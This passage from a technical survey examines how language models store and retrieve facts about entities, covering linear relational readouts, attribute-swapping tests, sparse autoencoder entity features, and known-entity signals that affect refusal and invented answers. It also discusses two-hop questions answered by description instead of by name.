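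Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that they could largely predict where the formula would work without looking at the relation. In OLMo 3 7B, the formula matched the model's answers for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. For each subject, they used the neutral prompt "X is known for" to estimate which tokens the model was most ready to produce, and noted how highly the relation's answer ranked among them. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success, and in six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. The attributes rate had a correlation of roughly zero or below in all seven models, so counting associated words in a vector is little help in predicting how easily a particular attribute can be read from it.

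Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because these tests check only the first token of an answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where 91 people had studied, the model answered "University" for 54 of them.

Their most informative experiment combined terms from the formulas for two different relations. W_r s depends on the subject, while b_r is the same for every subject. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and added the b_r for "capital" to the W_r s for "largest city". This hybrid named the right capital for 12 countries, as many as the proper formula, while b_r alone named none. The reverse hybrid named the right largest city for 8 countries, compared with 12 for the proper formula. So b_r seems to provide most of the information about which attribute is requested, and W_r s seems to provide fairly general information about the country.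 This looks more like adding a preference for capitals to a collection of things associated with the country than like reading one line of a form.

### Changing one attribute at a time

If a record has fields, it should be possible to change one and leave the others alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test of this from thousands of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. Suppose a method has identified the part of the vector at "Paris" that encodes its continent. The experimenter replaces that part with the corresponding part of the vector for Tokyo. "Paris is in the continent of" should now lead to "Asia", but "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The score for an attribute is

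½ (Cause + Isolation)

where Cause is the proportion of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value, and Isolation is the proportion in which the other attributes stay the same.

In Llama 2 7B, the best method learned directions in the vector that came as close as possible to changing the target attribute while preserving the others. It scored 60% on entities it had not seen in training and 66% on unseen prompts. Replacing the whole vector scored about 40%. These results are modest, because doing nothing would score about 50% by preserving all the other attributes, even though the target attribute would never change.

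Results varied widely between attributes. Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods they trained with labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is in the model. Separation improved with depth. For country, Isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. If Llama has fields, it seems to form them gradually as it processes the name.

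The link between country and language is not necessarily evidence against file retrieval. If Paris were in Japan, its inhabitants would probably speak Japanese, so a well-designed filing system might change both entries. *SAEBench* (2025) uses this pair to explain the RAVEL test, in which a model should place Paris in Japan and still give its language as French. Latitude and longitude are a better example of a failure, since neither determines the other. But both are coordinates, and the model may process them with some of the same directions.

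A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that the model has cleaner fields. Sun, Huang and colleagues (*HyperDAS*, 2025) got the best RAVEL results at the time, on Llama 3 8B, by training a second network to find the right token positions and directions. They warn that any powerful method might inject new information into a model instead of finding what is there. A method could learn to write "Asia" into the vector in a form that the model never uses on its own.

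### Adding up separate contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, give the most detailed version of the overlap account. Because the final vector is a sum and the step from it to the token scores is approximately linear, one can work out how much each component adds to the score of "Italy". They went further and split the output of each attention head according to the tokens it came from. Working mainly with Pythia 2.8B, they found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

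- Subject heads read from the subject's tokens and promote its attributes. They respond even when the question is about something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads read from the relation's tokens and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both and add both kinds of contribution.
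- MLP sublayers promote many answers of the requested type, without favouring the correct one.

An illustrative example with invented scores shows how this can work for "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject terms | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Relation terms | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

The subject terms alone give "Rome" the highest score, and the relation terms give "Italy" and "France" the same score. The sum of the two sets of terms is highest for "Italy", at 4, so no component has to look up an entry labelled "country". If these were the only three candidates, the softmax would give "Italy" a probability of 74%, compared with 36% from the subject terms alone.

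The evidence for this account comes from a small, handwritten set of short prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten tokens. The two kinds of information are also not fully separate, because some information about the subject reaches the relation's tokens before the heads read them. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

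### Why addition is not enough

A purely additive model would get some simple facts wrong. Suppose that Ada was born in Paris and died in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and died in Paris. Let p be how much more a person's name favours "Paris" than "Rome", and let q be the same quantity for a relation. To answer "Paris" for Ada's birth and Ben's death, the model needs

p(Ada) + q(born) > 0 and p(Ben) + q(died) > 0

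To answer "Rome" for Ada's death and Ben's birth, it needs

p(Ada) + q(died) < 0 and p(Ben) + q(born) < 0

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives p(Ada) + p(Ben) + q(born) + q(died) > 0. Adding the second pair gives a value less than zero for the same sum, so the four inequalities cannot all hold. A model that gets all four facts right must therefore have some component that responds to the combination of person and relation.

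The Colosseum example avoids the problem because Rome isn't a country. The experiment with capitals largely avoids it too, since a general preference for capitals is enough to favour Canberra over Sydney. A general preference for certain cities wouldn't distinguish a person's birthplace from their place of death, because people are born and die in every city, so swapping the terms for "born in" and "died in" would be a harder test of whether W_r reads a particular field.

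The construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, which gives each relation its own block of the subject's vector, solves the problem with a gate. Ada's vector would have "Paris" in the block for birth and "Rome" in the block for death. A simple gate computes

ReLU(x + g − 1)

where x is an entry in a block, between 0 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The relation sets g to 1 for the requested block and to 0 for the rest. When g is 1, the output is x. When g is 0, x − 1 can't be positive, so the output is 0. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one attention head per relation could do the same job without an MLP.

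Small transformers trained on artificial facts superimposed the attributes in each subject's vector rather than keeping them in separate blocks. A different linear map for each relation could still read the right attribute almost perfectly. When the experimenters swapped one attribute in the vector, the model's answer about that attribute changed to match, and its other answers mostly stayed the same. RAVEL tests for this result in ordinary language models.

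When the vectors were too short for the number of facts, most of the model's errors were attributes of the right subject, but not the attribute requested. These made up 78–84% of errors, compared with 0.37% by chance.

It's less clear that large language models contain such a gate. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps on the subject representations of three pretrained models, using facts from a human-curated dataset. The maps' top prediction was the first token of the right answer in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. Linear maps can therefore read attributes from the subject representations, but this doesn't show how the models select one.

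Selecting an attribute seems to be a separate skill from storing it. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied requests that leave the relation unstated, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where the answer should be "Greece". They trained a two-layer transformer on 256 artificial subjects with eight types of attribute. It learned the facts but almost never answered this kind of request correctly. After further training on such requests for half of the subjects, it could also answer them for the other half, as one would expect if the subjects' records shared a common layout.

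### Does overlap support descriptivism?

The additive account resembles the cluster theory of names because each constraint has a weight and the candidate with the largest total is selected. This resemblance alone does not show that language models recall facts by matching descriptions rather than by retrieving files.

The constraints converge on the answer, Italy, and not on the subject, the Colosseum. Descriptivism about access concerns how the model picks out the subject, so this convergence doesn't support it. The subject heads can promote "Italy" and "Rome" only because the model has already loaded information about the Colosseum. Similarly, a librarian could find a folder by its label, take out everything in it, and compare the contents with a list of countries. The librarian would then be searching for something that is both in the folder and on the list, but would still have found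 the folder by its label.

The reply succeeds against the inference from overlap to descriptivism. The two steps can fail separately, which supports the reply. In the small transformers, most errors were other attributes of the right subject. In OLMo, Rohweder and colleagues found readouts that fit the wrong subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the highest-ranked token after the neutral prompt was "whistlebl", apparently because of a law firm called Thommessen known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. These readouts were wrong before any relation was involved. The surname seems to have led to the wrong record, which is a filing error rather than a poor match between properties.

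However, the reply doesn't establish that models have files. The name might select the Colosseum's record as a label or by calling up a description, and which it does still depends on the evidence about names. Even if the reply is right, the model may find the answer itself through something close to a description, such as "a country associated with the Colosseum". That description is looser than an entry for the country where the building stands, and it could lead to a mistake if the subject had strong associations with another country.

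Overlap can also pick out a subject, but this takes additional neurons. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct an MLP in which any two parts of a fact retrieve the third. It returns the answer when given a subject and a relation, and it can also match a description by returning the subject when given the answer and the relation. For each pair of subject and answer, the MLP has three neurons, one each to output the answer, the relation and the subject. Deleting the neurons that output subjects would prevent the MLP from finding a subject by description but leave recall by name intact. So even when a network retrieves everything by overlap, finding an attribute and finding a subject can be independent abilities.

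### When the date changes the record

Some attributes change over time, such as the club that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. Niwa and colleagues found that a year in the prompt affects the answer both through the subject representation and directly at the last position. Blocking attention from the name to the year disrupted the answer most in the early and middle layers, while blocking attention from the last position to the year disrupted it from the middle layers onward.

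The effects of the two routes roughly add, as the additive account would suggest. Niwa and colleagues opened one route at a time and measured how much it raised the score of the right answer relative to an answer from another year. The sum of the two gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes open in three of the four models, and 7% below it in the fourth. The direct route works almost entirely through MLP sublayers. When the experimenters transferred the last position's signal about the year from one prompt to another but kept the MLP outputs at that position fixed, the transfer had almost no effect on the answer.

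The relation seems to act more like something that selects a field. Changing the relation altered which attention heads read the subject representation far more than changing the year did. Niwa and colleagues then removed what the most relation-sensitive heads took from the subject's last token. This changed a correct answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for randomly chosen heads that made similar contributions. The subject heads in Pythia promote the same attributes whatever the question is, but in these larger models much of the reading depends on the relation. Such a mechanism could get the facts about Ada and Ben right.

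The subject representation seems to vary with the year more for some relations than for others. The route through the subject accounted for 64–75% of the two routes' combined effect for positions that people held, but only 20–46% for sports teams. For a footballer's club, the model therefore chooses the right year mostly after it has built the subject representation.

The model might still be loading dated entries from one stable file on Ronaldo in its weights. Or "2010" and "Ronaldo" together might activate one group of neurons and "2020" and "Ronaldo" another, with no shared record of Ronaldo in the weights.

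An experimenter could use facts that don't change to test whether the model has one record of Ronaldo with dated entries. Suppose the vector from a 2010 prompt replaces the one in a 2020 prompt that asks where Ronaldo was born. If there is one record, the answer should stay the same. If the model starts to get birthplaces and other permanent facts wrong, "Ronaldo in 2010" is closer to having a record of its own. Niwa and colleagues tested only attributes that change.

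In every prompt, the year also came before the name. If the year comes after the name, as in "Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010 was", the model has to start from the same representation of Ronaldo for every year and apply the date afterwards.

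## Sparse autoencoder features for entities

If a model has one record of Cristiano Ronaldo with dated entries, some part of his subject representation should be the same in a 2010 prompt as in a 2020 prompt. That part is hard to find by looking at the vector because it overlaps with everything else the vector encodes. Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split such vectors into features that recur across many texts. Some of these features respond to one person or place, some to any entity the model recognises, and some to any entity it doesn't.

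### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a residual-stream vector x and computes an activation for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

Here e_i is a learned direction that the encoder compares with x, and c_i is a learned constant. If e_i · x is 3 and c_i is −1, the activation is 2. If e_i · x is only 0.5, the sum is negative and the activation is 0. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one learned direction d_i for each feature, in proportion to its activation:

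x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + … + f_F(x) d_F

where F is the number of features and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ ( f_1(x) |d_1| + … + f_F(x) |d_F| )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes the SAE to use fewer features at once. The penalty includes the length of each d_i because the SAE could otherwise halve an activation and double the length of d_i to get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

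There are usually many more features than entries in x. The reason is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

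### Features for particular entities

The best-known feature in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to similar bridges, other monuments and other tourist attractions.

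The feature doesn't depend on the bridge's English name. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in every language. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Other features respond to both names and descriptions of people, such as Rosalind Franklin and Margaret Thatcher, or of countries, such as Rwanda. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that entity features generally respond to images of an entity and to its name or description in many languages.

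A Chinese name for the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it have no tokens in common with the English name, so the model must have computed whatever the three share. This makes the match between them better evidence of persistence than a similarity between two English sentences that both name the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the feature affects the model's behavior. They fixed its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but this time it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature influences the output, but the effect looks more like a strong bias toward a topic than access to a record. The injection experiment with entity cells was more informative because it tested recall of particular facts about the entity.

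It's also debatable how specific the feature is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that at the feature's median activation, Claude 3 Opus rated the text as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair reply, but it means the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is the upper range of a broader signal. It's similarly unclear how specific the features for people are, since they are also active on relevant historical context. A passage about British politics in the 1980s needn't be about Thatcher, and a feature that responds to it may represent a topic in which she is prominent.

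*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* treats "features" as the most neutral term for all such units, but allows that many, including those for Rwanda and the bridge, may correspond to concepts. The same caution applies to equating features with files, because a feature could be the part of the vector that identifies the record, some of the record's contents, or a sign that the text is about San Francisco.

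### Contexts, layers and training runs

An entity feature could persist across contexts, across layers, or across separate training runs of the SAE. The evidence is best for contexts, but even there the ratings by Claude 3 Opus measure only specificity, the probability that the text is about the bridge when the feature is active. A test for persistence also needs sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active when the text is about the bridge. If a set of texts mentions the bridge 400 times and the feature is active on 100 of those mentions and nowhere else, its specificity is 100% but its sensitivity is only 25%, and the model must represent the bridge in some other way in the remaining 300 cases. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, and they present the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

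The results come from one layer, so they don't show whether the model represents the bridge in the same way throughout its processing. An SAE for another layer would have its own features, which a researcher would have to match with the first set. The model might keep one representation of the bridge across layers or form a series of different ones, each leading to the next. Either would be compatible with a file in the weights, but patching a single layer would test only one stage of the processing.

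If a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random starting point, had no feature for the bridge, it would be risky to treat the first SAE's feature as part of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) is about this problem, and both *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cite it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a rough check on Claude 3 Sonnet. Of the 22 safety-related features Anthropic listed for the smallest SAE, only 7 had a counterpart in the list for the largest. A reader objected that the lists were probably not exhaustive and expected a proper search to find some of the missing features. The two SAEs also differ in size, so the comparison can't show how much the random starting point matters.

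The number of features for an entity also depends heavily on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, which split into two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. They call this feature splitting. All three SAEs were trained on the same model, so counting features can't tell us how many files the model has on the city. The eleven features might represent parts or aspects of San Francisco, in which case a single file could use all of them.

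A small SAE can also miss entities altogether. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Whether a concept got its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training data. A concept had a 50% chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For an SAE with 12 million features in use, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. They would expect to need about a billion features in use to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

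They add that the model's vectors can still contain information about a concept that has no feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. This is a small description, and a loose reading of "large" would also include Buffalo. If the model represented an obscure borough only by a combination like this, it would have no separate record of the borough. But a missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks such a record, because the SAE may have been too small to find the feature.

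### Is the Einstein feature a bundle of properties?

The main challenge to entity features comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Leask and colleagues define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and compared them by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction added something the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

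In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Other features in larger SAEs each resembled several features of a smaller SAE and seemed to combine them.

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would do this. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large SAE has room for nine features, one for each combination, and uses only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, and the vector for a blue square is their sum, the penalty with separate features is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single "blue square" feature has to produce a vector of length √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Learning a feature for the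 combination therefore reduces the penalty by about 30%, even though the network has no separate representation of that combination.

An Einstein feature could arise in the same way. The model may represent Einstein only as a sum of directions for scientists, Germany, fame and so on, and the SAE may give this combination its own feature because it occurs so often. Leask and colleagues tested whether features break down like this by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 more general ones, using about four on average. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

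The parts usually make sense. When Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some parts are odd, though. For example, the feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

A descriptivist could take the Einstein result at face value, as a feature for a person that turns out to be a list of his properties. But the meta-SAE would probably have produced such a list in any case. It had 2,304 directions for 49,152 features, or one for every 21, so it couldn't give each entity a part of its own and had to rely on parts that many features share. A better question is how much these parts leave out. On average, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. We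 can write the direction for Einstein as

d = (sum of the general parts) + r

where r is whatever remains. If Einstein is typical, r makes up about 45% of the squared length of d, so it is about two-thirds as long as d itself (√0.45 ≈ 0.67). It may contain finer properties that a larger meta-SAE would have found, or noise, or something that identifies Einstein without describing him.

The general parts also don't identify Einstein. Carl Friedrich Gauss was a famous German scientist who ran an observatory and worked on electromagnetism, so he fits everything on the list except the capital E, which describes the name.

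Even a complete breakdown into properties wouldn't show how the model found its information. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so the early MLP sublayers could already have enriched the subject representation by layer 8. As with the attributes in the vector for Beats Music, the model may have used "scientist" and "German" to find the record, or it may have retrieved them with the record.

An experimenter could learn more by testing the two terms separately, first adding only the general parts to the vector for an unnamed person and asking where the person was born, then doing the same with only r. If r alone leads to "Ulm" and the general parts lead to some likely German city, the feature contains something close to a label. If neither works alone but their sum does, the feature is more like a description that needs all its parts. Leask and colleagues didn't test how the model uses the parts, and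 they note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Other features respond to entities in general. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about the attributes of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then examined the last token of each name with SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on every layer of the models.

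For each feature, they computed the proportion of known entities on which it was active, f_known, and the same proportion for unknown entities, f_unknown. The separation score for detecting known entities is

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

and the score for detecting unknown entities is the reverse. A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would have a score of 0.85. To find the most general features, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature for which this was highest. A feature that worked perfectly for players and badly for songs would therefore lose to one that worked fairly well for everything. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

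In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The known-entity feature is active on LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity feature is active on an invented player (Wilson Brown), city (Anthon) and film (*20 Angry Men*). The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the vectors at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question:

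x_new = x + α d

Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than it refused otherwise. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

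The interventions were strong, with α at about twice the length of the vectors they modified. In one series of examples about a player called Leo Barnhorst, the unmodified model states that he was born in Berlin. At moderate intervention strengths it declines to answer, and at higher ones it starts to discuss a soccer player called Leo Barnhart. The features work in the chat version even though the SAEs came from the version before chat training, so that training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

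Ferrando and colleagues also found a way the signal could affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes attend more to the last token of a name if the entity is known. Using a random direction as a control, they found that adding the unknown-entity feature at that token reduced the heads' attention to it, even for known entities, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. They propose that the feature changes the key vector at the name, which later heads use to compute their attention to that token. If so, recognition would be part of extraction, because the model would read less from the representation of a subject it had marked as unfamiliar.

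### Does recognition mean that a file exists?

The recognition features are the same for LeBron James and San Francisco, so they can't select either one's record. At most they indicate that the model has a record for the name. The definition of "known" supports this reading, because an entity counts as known if the model can recall facts about it.

But a feature that detected familiar names would be active in nearly all the same cases, because entities that a model can recall facts about tend to have names it has often seen. In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature, which hints that the features track familiarity. A good filing system would find Jordan's file despite the extra letter, as the entity cell for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5 seems to do with most misspellings. One could test the two explanations on a photographer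 whose name appears in thousands of picture credits, but never in a text that reveals anything else about the person. If the known-entity feature is active on the name but the model can't answer any question about the photographer, the feature detects familiarity.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how a similar signal works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP sublayers. Replacing the neurons with these features made it possible to see how one feature raises or lowers another for a given prompt.

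When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him. The tracing suggests that "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. "Unfamiliar name" features respond to the tokens of Batkin's name and strengthen the "can't answer" features. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name one, but the "can't answer" features have a stronger effect on the response.

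When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The general "known" features depend on features for a particular man, as one would expect if the model first found his record and then registered that it had found one. The model can refuse a question about Batkin without any such step, because refusal is the default.

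Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by intervening in the model. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" when they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt. So the features can be active when there is no information to retrieve, and the model then gives an answer of the right type anyway.

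Activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model refuse, and interventions generally had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. If recognition works partly by changing how much the heads attend to a name, as it seems to in Gemma, these circuits would omit that part.

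### Karpathy's missing paper

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model declined to name any.

The difference seems to come from the recognition signal. Several features active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, but none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the experimenters inhibited the "known answer" features enough in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused.

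This could be described as a file without the requested entry. The model recognises Karpathy and has some information about him, including his field, but it cannot retrieve the title of any of his papers. The recognition signal responds to the person, so it suppresses the refusal anyway, and the model guesses a title that fits the field. On this description, the error arises because the refusal depends on whether there is a file, not on whether the file contains the answer.

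The case supports part of this description. The model must be able to recognise a person without having the answer to a particular question about them, or it would not have made this kind of mistake. If it had stored only independent question-and-answer pairs, with no shared information about Karpathy, it would have had less reason to treat the question about his papers as answerable.

The shared information could still be a loose set of associations. Karpathy's name may activate "deep learning", which makes a famous paper likely, without anything that works as a record of him. Cheang and colleagues' example of Obama and Chicago has the same structure. It is also unclear whether an entry is missing, because Haiku may have learned the titles of Karpathy's papers and failed to retrieve them from this question. One could check by giving it a title and asking who wrote the paper, or by asking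 it to pick his paper from a list. If it succeeded, the file would contain the information and the problem would be in reading it.

A separate signal for missing entries may exist. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when a chat model didn't refuse. They examined a token after the question, where the vector can contain information about both the entity and the attribute. In an 18-layer Gemma model, the best feature scored 0.73 at predicting errors, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, it responds to passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. If Haiku has such a feature and it was active for Karpathy, the model had some indication that the title was missing, but this didn't stop it from answering.

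### Features or neurons

Because features depend on the size and training of the SAE, some researchers have gone back to studying neurons, which are part of the model itself. In 2024 the evidence seemed to favor features. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations, and found the features significantly more interpretable. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They took this to mean that the SAE had found something that inspecting neurons would have missed.

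*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* drew the opposite conclusion from the correlations. In a simulation with random activations, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation below 0.02, so 0.3 is far above chance. The two conclusions can both be right, because a feature may depend on particular neurons without matching any single one. This would happen if the information about a person were spread over several neurons that his name activates.

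Later evidence is more favourable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons perform as well as circuits made of the same small number of SAE features. This fits the small difference Ye and colleagues found between neurons and SAE features on standard benchmarks. The paper also reproduces earlier results from cross-layer transcoders, the tool behind the Jordan and Batkin circuits.

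Sparse autoencoder features can vary between training runs, but two researchers who study the same model will find the same neurons. Studying neurons still doesn't settle whether the model keeps a file for each entity. Every neuron could respond to something easy to interpret, such as baseball, without any of them standing for a particular player. Entity cells would be an exception, but the evidence for them comes mostly from Qwen2.5.

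A neuron in an early layer may respond to a name and add information to the residual stream, while a feature in the middle layers may pick up the combined output of many such neurons. If so, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence about the copy of a file that the model has already loaded, and it can't show whether the model selected that file by a label or a description.

Suppressing the feature could still show whether the model uses the shared part of the vector to recall facts. An experimenter could suppress it while asking for the Golden Gate Bridge's length, colour and opening year, in English and in Greek, and ask the same questions about the nearby Bay Bridge as a control. If the model got every answer about the Golden Gate Bridge wrong but still answered correctly about the Bay Bridge, the feature would be part of a record that persists across contexts. If the model merely stopped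 bringing up San Francisco but still gave the right length, the feature would be a marker of the topic, and the facts would be somewhere else.

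## Asking by description instead of by name

Some sparse autoencoder features respond both to a person's name and to a description of that person, but they don't show how a model gets from the description to the person. Researchers can study that step by asking for the same fact twice, once by name and once by description. For example, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" and "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" have the same answer, Lula.

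If a model picks out entities by their properties, a description that fits only one person should work about as well as that person's name. If it instead looks up records by name, it has to identify the person described before it can find the record. That takes extra layers, so the model should sometimes fail even when it can answer each half of the question separately. Researchers call this kind of question a two-hop question and the entity in the middle, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity.

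Most descriptions in the experiments contain a name. Given "the singer of 'Superstition'", a model could look up the song by its title and then find the singer, so file retrieval could handle both steps. A description without names, such as "the blind American soul singer who plays the harmonica", would be a purer test.

### Finding the bridge entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. They applied vocabulary projection to the vector at the last token of the description. Their "entity recall score" was the resulting log probability of the first token of the name of the bridge entity, which is the entity described. For a prompt that mentioned the singer of "Superstition", they compared the score for "Stevie" with its score when the prompt instead mentioned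 the singer of "Thriller" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

If the description made no difference, the original prompt would score higher half of the time. At the best layer of the smallest model, it scored higher in 71% of cases when the song changed and 63% when the relation changed. In the largest model, it scored higher in 78% and 76% of cases. Changing the relation is the better control, because the song's title could bring up Stevie Wonder by association whatever the rest of the description was. The 71% also comes from the model's last layer, where the score is just the probability of "Stevie" as the next word, and no later layer can use that vector to look up his mother.

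To test whether recalling Stevie Wonder helps with the rest of the question, Yang and colleagues changed the vector x in the direction that raises the recall score R most steeply:

x(α) = x + α ∇R(x)

They then checked whether a very small change of this kind made the model's output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in up to 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, where 50% is chance. With different songs as the control, both effects occurred together in up to 46% of cases in the smallest model. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but about what one would expect if the two effects were unrelated (0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45). Results varied widely between types of question. Both effects were strong in all three models for questions about the president of the country with a certain national anthem.

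Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied when each step happens, using questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To exclude shortcuts, they discarded questions that a model could still answer after they deleted either "Imagine" or "the performer of". They decoded each vector by inserting it into another prompt that gets the model to name and describe what the vector represents.

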